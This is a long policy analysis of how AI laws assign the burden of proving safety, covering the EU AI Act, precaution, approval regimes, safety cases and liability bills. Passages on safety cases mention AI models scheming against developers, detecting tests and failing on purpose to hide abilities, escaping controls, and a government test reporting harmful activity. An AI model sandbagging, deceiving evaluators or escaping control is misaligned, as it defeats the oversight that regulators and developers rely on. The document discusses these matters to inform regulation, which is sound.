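Developers don't need permission under the EU's AI Act to release a model. The Commission can examine a model, and it can order safeguards if the examination raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn. That wording is close to the standard in *Artegodan*. The Commission needs evidence, but it doesn't need proof that a catastrophe is likely. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU, including American companies, if they place models on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows.

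The Act reflects the EU's conditions only in part. Its heaviest duties fall on the most capable models, which is roughly proportionate. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and a developer can ask it to reconsider a model's status. But the duties do not lapse if years of testing find no danger. The developer also provides most of the scientific assessment, although it has the most to lose from a bad result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act does not require outside evaluators, a requirement as contested in Europe as in American states.

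In 2026 the EU eased other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 to cut paperwork and give companies more time, and lawmakers agreed on them in May 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes were in force by late July and expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for models with systemic risk stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review reports, and the Commission's power to fine developers who break them began in August 2026.

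The text of the EU AI Act does not directly address human extinction, as Druzin and colleagues complain, but its code of practice for developers covers loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

### Precaution on both sides

Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known objection to strong forms of the principle. Nearly every option carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against taking such risks forbids nearly all of them. Sunstein writes that the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between" (quoted in Druzin et al.). Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones, and some patients die waiting.

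The testing rule has the same problem. Suppose new models would help doctors save 5,000 lives a year, and testing delays them by a week, so about 100 people die who would have been saved. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people and testing reduces the risk by a fifth, the rule saves more lives than it loses only if the yearly chance of catastrophe without testing is above about 1 in 20. Anyone who invokes precaution to protect the 10,000 has to explain why it doesn't also protect the 100, and the explanation has to involve probabilities.

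The objection is much less serious for the weak form, which doesn't forbid anything. A government can weigh the lives lost to delay when it judges whether a measure is cost-effective.

Critics of AI regulation make a broader version of the argument. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for a technology think tank in 2019, warned that precaution would limit innovation and discourage people from using AI, and that it rested on exaggerated fears. Others suspect that precaution is disguised protectionism, which is a natural suspicion when European rules fall mainly on American developers. The Commission lists disguised protectionism as an abuse to avoid in its guidance. These critics are right that the lost benefits of a delay are easy to overlook, since nobody can name the patient a delayed model would have saved. But whether the fears are exaggerated still depends on *p*.

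The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes a more specific criticism. It finds that precautionary risk-management methods suit older AI systems better than large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead. Such rules would work for a medical chatbot, because the company that offers it has to describe what it is for. They would do little about a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack, because he would not disclose that use to a regulator.

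Sunstein accepts an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. Officials then need less evidence of danger and may insist on a large margin of safety, but they should still choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. Druzin and colleagues reasonably cite this exception against opponents of AI regulation who rely on Sunstein. But it is narrower than it looks, because it applies only when nobody can assign probabilities, and his later work on uncertainty allows for rough ranges. It is also unclear how the exception applies when regulation could itself lead to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying the AI tools that would stop an engineered pandemic.

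### Planning for the worst case

The decision rule that best fits such an exception is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

The table below applies it to one year of AI policy. As before, the catastrophe kills 10,000 people, a loss of $130 billion, and the testing rule costs $2.2 billion, including the cost of a week's delay. A third option is to ban new frontier models, which gives up the $100 billion a year they would add. For simplicity, we assume the ban prevents any catastrophe.

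| Losses in billions of dollars | No catastrophe threatens | One threatens, and tests would catch it | One threatens, and tests would miss it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Testing rule | 2.2 | 2.2 | 132.2 | 132.2 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An official following maximin would choose the ban even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. An official comparing expected losses would choose the ban over doing nothing only if that chance were above 77 percent.

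Maximin also ranks the testing rule last. Tests make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the worst case with tests is the same disaster plus the cost of the tests. Maximin does not take probability into account, and almost every realistic safety measure works by lowering a probability. If the catastrophe killed 5,000 people instead of 10,000, the loss would be $65 billion and maximin would recommend no rule instead of a ban, but it would never recommend the tests, whatever the size of the loss. People who want moderate AI regulation should therefore be wary of the maximin argument.

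The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed maximin could never cross a street. Defenders reply that it suits only some decisions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave conditions for using maximin, which he took largely from John Rawls, who had used it in his theory of justice. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the outcome maximin guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

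A ban on frontier models fits these conditions badly. Some probability estimates exist, though they are poor, and many people care a great deal about the medicine and economic growth they would give up. A narrower law that stopped models from giving detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious would fit better, because most users would lose nothing they wanted, and without the law the result could be a pandemic.

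Gardiner's requirement of realism is also the usual answer to the objection that any imaginable disaster would govern policy. Without it, someone could defeat any proposal by inventing a worse disaster that the proposal might cause, because maximin, unlike the dismal theorem, doesn't require a probability for each outcome. Calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability is above some minimum, so Gardiner's version doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. But judging whether a chance is worth taking seriously is much easier than assigning it a probability, and is close to the requirement in *Pfizer* that a risk be more than conjecture.

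### Does international law already require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI, rather than merely allowing them to take precautions. On their account, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They consider many experts' alarm about AI enough to meet the threshold of a serious or irreversible threat, so states must act with due diligence. They also argue that people can use the human right to life to enforce that duty before international tribunals.

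Some legal authority supports the precautionary principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even when scientific evidence is insufficient. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the Rio Declaration when it found that Romania had violated residents' right to private and family life by failing to assess industrial risks properly and inform the public.

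Neither case comes close to establishing a duty to regulate AI. The mining regulations had made the precautionary approach binding on the states concerned, and no comparable regulations exist for AI. In the other case, Romania had allowed a gold-processing plant to keep running after a cyanide spill, so the danger was not speculative.

A good deal of legal authority also casts doubt on the precautionary principle's legal status and on whether it shifts the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues fairly cite much of it in their notes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body said that the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse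 the burden of proof under the river treaty at issue. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to bear that burden, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

Even a court that accepted the duty would probably not order much. In 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal cited "prudence and caution" but only told the two countries to share information, and did not stop the plant. A government that had studied AI risk and chosen disclosure rules could plausibly say it had been diligent. American courts would be even less likely to help, because the United States ratified the main treaty on the right to life while declaring that its rights are not directly enforceable in court. The claimed duty is better understood as a proposal for how the law should develop.

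International law is more useful to a government that has already decided to regulate. In a 2001 dispute over France's asbestos ban, the WTO's appeals body held that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. If a foreign government challenged the testing rule as a trade barrier, the United States could point to the many respected researchers who fear a catastrophe, even if most experts thought one unlikely.

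### Recombinant DNA as provisional precaution

Molecular biologists tried something like the EU's approach before the EU had formulated it. By 1974 they could splice genes from one organism into another, usually a common laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape and infect people. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, even though they had no evidence that any experiment had harmed anyone. The experiments included putting genes from animal viruses, or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, into bacteria.

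The moratorium was voluntary, covered only part of the field and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. Researchers funded by the NIH had to follow the guidelines, while private companies did so voluntarily.

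NIH scientists then tested the fear directly. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other specialists concluded that the laboratory strain was too weak to start an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

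The delay held back some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to work at a military laboratory in England because the guidelines required such high security, and the attempt failed. A rival team working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated less strictly, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. The drug still arrived, and scientists gave up fairly little to find out whether the danger was real.

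The episode is a good precedent for rules that change with the evidence, but much of what made it work is missing in AI. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withhold grants, whereas private companies pay for frontier models. Biologists could also run an experiment that came close to answering the question. *E. coli* stayed the same while they studied it, so a reassuring result in 1979 was still valid in 1982. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about next year's model, which may be far more capable. An AI agency might therefore relax its rules for models that have been on the market for a while and keep them for new ones.

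### The testing rule under the weak form

American law has no general precautionary principle, though particular statutes, such as the one in *Ethyl*, allow precaution. If Congress copied Principle 15 into an AI statute, an agency that wanted the testing rule would first have to identify a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Cyberattacks would again be the easiest threat to document, and the agency could argue that publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

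A developer could then no longer defeat the rule by pointing out that nobody has proved *p*, but it could still argue about cost-effectiveness. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis only identifies which measure reaches a given level of safety most cheaply. On the earlier figures, audits cost about $3.3 million for each percentage point of danger they remove, and tests cost $10 million. Moving from audits to tests costs $20 million for each extra point. As under the least-burdensome test, the choice depends on the target. Audits are enough if the agency wants to remove 12 percent of the danger, but not 20 percent. Principle 15 doesn't specify a target, so the agency would still have to judge how likely and how bad a catastrophe is.

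The agency would also do well to adopt the EU's conditions. It could publish the scientific assessment behind the rule, give the rule an expiry date and state in advance which results would lead it to relax the tests. For instance, it might exempt a type of model if, in 20 consecutive releases, outside testers had found no dangerous ability that the developers had missed. Even 20 clean results would leave a good deal of doubt. If testers would find such an ability in one release in ten, they would have about a 12 percent chance of finding none in 20. The agency would have to decide whether that was reassuring enough, and watch for new models that no longer resembled those already tested.

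The agency would also need evidence each time it delayed a release. Under the *Pfizer* standard, a test showing that a model could take over a hospital's network would justify a delay while the developer fixed the problem, even if nobody could say how likely an attack was. If the testers found nothing, a general worry that the model might have hidden abilities would be too close to conjecture to justify a delay. Most hard cases would fall between these two, as when a model behaved well but seemed to detect that it was being tested. The agency could reasonably order a short delay for further tests, but it would need a better reason each time it extended the delay.

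## Making the developer prove safety

Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until its maker has supplied evidence that it is safe. The agency doesn't need any evidence of danger to hold the product back, whereas even a precautionary rule usually requires some.

### Drugs, chemicals and aircraft

American drug law reached this default in two steps. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it untested, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for approval and also provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA must refuse approval if the tests don't show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information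 to tell.

An approved drug can still be harmful. The FDA weighs risks against benefits, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. Trials also miss rare reactions. If none of *n* patients has a reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. So even if nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has the reaction, it could still affect about 1 in 1,000. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

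Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016. Until then, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start if EPA did nothing. Now EPA must reach a finding on every new chemical. The company can proceed freely only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If EPA has too little information to judge, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has enough. But the company generally has to submit only the safety data it already has, so EPA does much of the work of assessing safety, often by estimating toxicity from similar chemicals.

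Aircraft makers face the most demanding numerical standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The maker must show that no single failure would be catastrophic and that any catastrophic combination of failures is "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets that phrase as a chance on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

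That number came from British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them.

To meet the standard, engineers list the ways a system could fail, rate how bad each would be, and trace the combinations of faults that could cause the worst ones. They then multiply the chances of separate faults, as nuclear engineers do. For example, if a working part has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing each hour, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. Engineers must also show that no single cause, such as a fire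 or a maintenance mistake, is likely to disable both parts. The FAA treats the final number as supporting evidence that can't replace engineering judgement.

Software is harder to prove safe because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't help much. For one program in an earlier experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken about 340,000 years.

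Aircraft makers prove the reliability of complex software partly through *development assurance*, which the FAA accepts alongside testing. It is evidence that the maker specified what the system must do, checked the design against those requirements and made sure that faults would stay contained. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be.

Even this kind of proof depends on its assumptions. Boeing let a single sensor trigger a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to make applicants document how quickly pilots would need to respond to failures.

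### How much evidence the agency may ask for

Congress can require a company to prove that its product is safe and still limit what officials may demand. It set such limits for medical devices in 1997 and strengthened them in 2012 and 2016. The maker of a high-risk device must provide "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. If the FDA wants more information to establish this, it must consider the "least burdensome appropriate means" of doing so. FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019) tells staff to ask for what they need to know, not what would be "nice to know". Staff should consider published studies or foreign data before asking for a new trial, and should let companies collect some evidence after the device is on sale.

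These provisions expressly leave the approval standard unchanged. EPA lost its asbestos ban because it hadn't shown that lighter restrictions would be inadequate. The FDA, by contrast, withholds approval from a device that lacks enough evidence, and never has to show that the device is dangerous.

| Product | What the maker must provide | What happens if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Proof of safety and substantial evidence that it works | The company can't sell it |
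| High-risk medical device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, by the least burdensome appropriate means | The company can't sell it |
| New chemical | The safety data the company already has | EPA must restrict or prohibit it until the evidence is sufficient |
| Aircraft system | Proof that no single failure is catastrophic and that catastrophic combinations are extremely improbable | The FAA doesn't certify the aircraft |

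A similar provision for AI would stop an agency from demanding tests that couldn't change its decision. If a model plainly lacked the knowledge to help make a pathogen, for example, the developer wouldn't have to test its safeguards against that use. But the minimum evidence is easier to identify for a heart valve than for a frontier model, because device makers and the FDA have decades of experience with how devices fail. Developers could therefore dispute the need for almost any new AI test.

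The standard of proof can matter more than who has the burden. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 30 percent. If the developer must show that the model is more likely than not to be safe, it can release the model. If the agency must show only a 10 percent chance of danger, it can stop the release. In this case, putting the burden on the developer is the more permissive rule. But with no evidence at all, the first rule stops the release and the second allows it.

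### What safety cases have shown so far

Developers who had to prove safety would probably submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model to the public won't materially help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence supports them. The developer should also identify what could go wrong and state how confident it is.

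For AI, the main claim can rest on the model's inability to cause the harm, on safeguards and monitoring that would prevent it, or on evidence that the model is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. Arguments from inability are the easiest to test, but they stop working as models become more capable.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case early in the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs around the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that aircraft are safe because of how engineers design them, and that the absence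 of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Its researchers argued that the model lacked the necessary abilities. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that the case also relied on oversight of the model, so a customer who used the model without that oversight couldn't rely on the conclusion. They tried to build on the case for an imaginary robotics company that wanted AI to write its robots' software. They conclude that customers like this company need safety cases for the underlying models, which developers don't currently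 provide.

Anthropic has published the most extensive series of reports. It removed some text from the public version of its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) but gave the full text to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered several dangers, including that a model could automate research and so speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic rated that risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6.

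METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent, which could still be far above "very low". Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation.

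If Anthropic had needed approval based on its own report, it should have been refused, even though the reviewers thought the report's conclusion was right. Some of the evidence that persuaded them existed only because the model was already on sale, so a strict approval system would have prevented anyone from collecting it.

Later reports were less reassuring. In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the overall risk from its more capable Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than before. It admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was a British government test of Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual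 safeguards. The testers reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity". Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that test when it published its report.

These documents support fairly narrow claims: that a particular model failed at certain dangerous tasks, or that testers found no sign of hidden aims. Tests can't yet establish that a capable model is aligned, because the model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, or even fail on purpose to hide an ability. Tests also can't establish very low failure rates. If 100,000 test conversations produced no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be about 1 in 33,000, which would mean about 30,000 dangerous answers a day at a billion conversations a day.

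### Approval regulation and its legal obstacles

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advocate *approval regulation*, under which a developer would need official permission to train a frontier model, publish its weights or let customers use it. They argue that governments usually create such systems after a disaster. Congress set up the FAA, for example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that society would get a second chance after losing control of an AI system more capable than people.

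Congress would have to authorise the system, and the usual procedure for writing regulations might be too slow to keep up with AI. Even if a statute made developers prove safety, judges could use the First Amendment to move the burden back to the agency. If releasing a model counts as protected speech, a licence requirement restrains speech in advance. Courts allow some licensing of this kind, but Mark and Scher explain that the government must then have clear standards, decide promptly, allow appeals to a court and bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

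Mark and Scher think courts probably wouldn't protect a model's weights as speech, because weights instruct a machine rather than express ideas to people. They expect more protection for training algorithms and for text that people produce with a model. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because of what it does. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon is harder to classify, since it examines what the model writes. The government might then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing attacks with biological weapons would probably qualify, but a less concrete fear of losing control of AI might not.

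Congress could reduce this legal risk by making developers pay for tests and submit the results, but leaving the agency with the burden of justifying a refusal. It could also set a low standard of proof for refusals. The agency would still struggle to justify a refusal when the tests were inconclusive, which is when premarket approval matters most.

### Would a duty to prove safety be a ban?

Critics object that nobody knows what proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, so requiring it would amount to banning new models. If officials accepted weaker evidence to avoid a ban, developers might produce thousands of pages that had little to do with the danger, and only large companies could afford to produce them.

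Existing approval systems don't demand absolute proof of safety, which the objection rightly says developers can't give. The FAA sets no probability limit for a fault that merely inconveniences passengers, and sets stricter limits as the possible harm grows. An AI agency could likewise ask little of a model no more capable than those already in wide use, much as the FDA clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The AI agency would have to watch for a long series of small steps, each equivalent to the last, that ended with a far more dangerous model.

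Limited deployment is another answer. Drug companies gather evidence by giving unapproved drugs to a small number of volunteers under supervision. Anthropic has released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. An approval system could let a developer widen access as evidence accumulated. This approach works well for dangers that grow with the number of users, but less well for a model that could escape its controls. One copy might be enough to cause serious harm, and the escape could happen during internal testing, as in the Hugging Face incident.

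Developers could also prove specific claims. Testers can run a controlled trial to see whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help, or pay specialists to attack its safeguards for 1,000 hours. An agency could define a passing result for either test in advance, and a developer could realistically achieve it, though neither result would prove that the model is safe in general. The agency would then have to choose claims that cover the worst dangers.

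These answers meet the objection for many models, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe and that outsiders could trust only if it were aligned. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that rests on alignment, and they call the extra evidence needed to move from everyday reliability to aviation's standard "massive". For such a model, a duty to prove safety would be a ban until research improved. Some supporters want that result, and they should defend it as a ban.

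This system would cost much more than the testing rule. On the earlier assumption about the value of new models, a six-month delay would cost $50 billion a year. For a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, a $130 billion loss, a system that removed all the danger would break even only if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were nearly 40 percent. For one that kills a million people, a system that removed half the danger would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 130. Long delays are therefore hard to justify except against very large or fairly likely catastrophes.

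### Strict liability

Legislators could make developers pay for harm a model causes, instead of deciding in advance whether it is safe. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, but must still prove that the company's activity caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to blasting and some other unusually dangerous activities.

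In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and those developers would then divide the cost. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to pass the cost to a customer.

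The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues mainly that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design and safety decisions, and that reasonable care doesn't remove the danger. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also find that secrecy at AI companies makes liability hard to establish, and propose that developers keep fuller safety records.

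Strict liability also reduces the need for officials to estimate *p*. A developer that expects to pay for the whole loss has a financial reason to compare *p* × *r* × *L* with *C* itself, using information that regulators lack. It would take any precaution worth its cost, even if no court or agency had identified it.

Under the bill, a developer that published open weights would be liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so victims would have to argue about what the developer could have predicted. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 took nearly the opposite approach. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit developers' liability for mass harm if they published safety reports and showed that they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly.

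The main weakness of strict liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose one developer accounts for the whole cost and danger in the testing example, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 100. Tests would prevent an expected loss of $260 million a year and cost $200 million, so they are worth doing. But if the developer has only $50 billion to lose, the tests save it just $100 million a year in expected payments, so it does better financially by skipping them. It would need at least $100 billion to lose for the tests to save it as much as they cost. The gap between the harm and what the developer can pay grows with the size of the catastrophe, and liability couldn't be enforced at all after human extinction.

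Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that relying on liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Under a negligence rule, a company that investigates a danger may create evidence against itself. Strict liability weakens this incentive to stay ignorant, because victims don't need to prove what the company knew, but the company may still have too few assets to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

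Congress addressed the limited assets of nuclear operators by requiring insurance. Each reactor site carries $500 million of cover, and the operators together must contribute to a fund that brings the total to about $16 billion, although the law caps their liability. The model bill requires neither insurance nor a minimum amount of capital. A legislature could add both, but $16 billion would cover only about an eighth of the loss in the example. An insurer would also want evidence before setting a price, so a developer might have to present a safety case to the insurer instead of to an agency.

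## How AI laws and bills assign the burden

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, the three American states that have them, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and none makes the developer strictly liable for a catastrophe. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, including one to shut down a model, but none of their proposals had become law by late November 2026.

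In each law or bill, a few phrases determine the burden of proof by specifying how severe the harm must be, who must show what, how convincing the evidence must be, and what happens to the model if nobody can meet that standard.

### State laws, from reasonable care to disclosure

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than any law now in force. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and they could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from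 a serious crime that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too.

An earlier version of the bill had required "reasonable assurance", the phrase Congress uses for high-risk medical devices. Legislators changed it to "reasonable care" in August 2024, which shifted much of the burden to the state. A developer with inconclusive tests would have struggled to show reasonable assurance. Under the final wording, the state's attorney general would have had to prove in court that the developer had been careless or that the risk was unreasonable. To collect civil penalties for most violations, the attorney general would also have had to show that the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

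Reasonable care is the standard Judge Hand applied to the barge owner. Courts applying it assess each precaution separately, so a developer that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard would have been at fault no matter how useful its model was.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, dropped the duty of care. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers must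 publish a report when they release a new model.

To win a case, the state must prove that a developer failed to publish, report or follow its own framework, or that it made false statements. Nobody has to prove that the model is safe or dangerous. A developer whose framework accepted a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe would probably comply if it disclosed that figure and followed the framework. Disclosure would still put some pressure on the company, because customers, journalists and lawyers for injured people could quote the figure.

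New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten version drops the ban on deployment, uses California's threshold, and takes effect in January 2027.

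Illinois's SB 315 uses largely the same definition of catastrophic risk but adds independent audits of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An audit can show that a developer broke its promises, but none of these laws blocks a model's release when evidence about the model is missing.

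California may change this. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office released recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards. If the legislature adopted such standards, a developer could no longer comply by choosing how much risk to accept and disclosing it. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California's proposals, like some in Congress, would also allow emergency shutdowns. The federal task force that President Trump created in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws could target all three states' laws.

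### Weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

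The two sponsors kept that definition when they introduced the draft's main frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Trahan proposed revisions to it in November. The introduced bill requires these assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It uses California's figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion and adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers.

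The bill also restores a requirement, left out of the June draft, that the harm come from a single incident. If a model helped with ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people, the 200 deaths could count towards the threshold under the draft but not under the bill.

The definition also addresses marginal risk by excluding information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers. It might still have a defence under a different clause, which counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". Help from the rival's model is arguably publicly available if the model is free to download.

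To apply the benefit test, an auditor would have to estimate what a model is worth and how much catastrophic risk remains after the developer's safeguards. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users, and a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, a loss valued at $130 billion. The benefits exceed the expected loss if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 6.5. At 1 in 10, the expected loss is $13 billion a year, and the auditor could find the mitigation acceptable. If ten such models each carried an independent 1-in-10 chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 65 percent.

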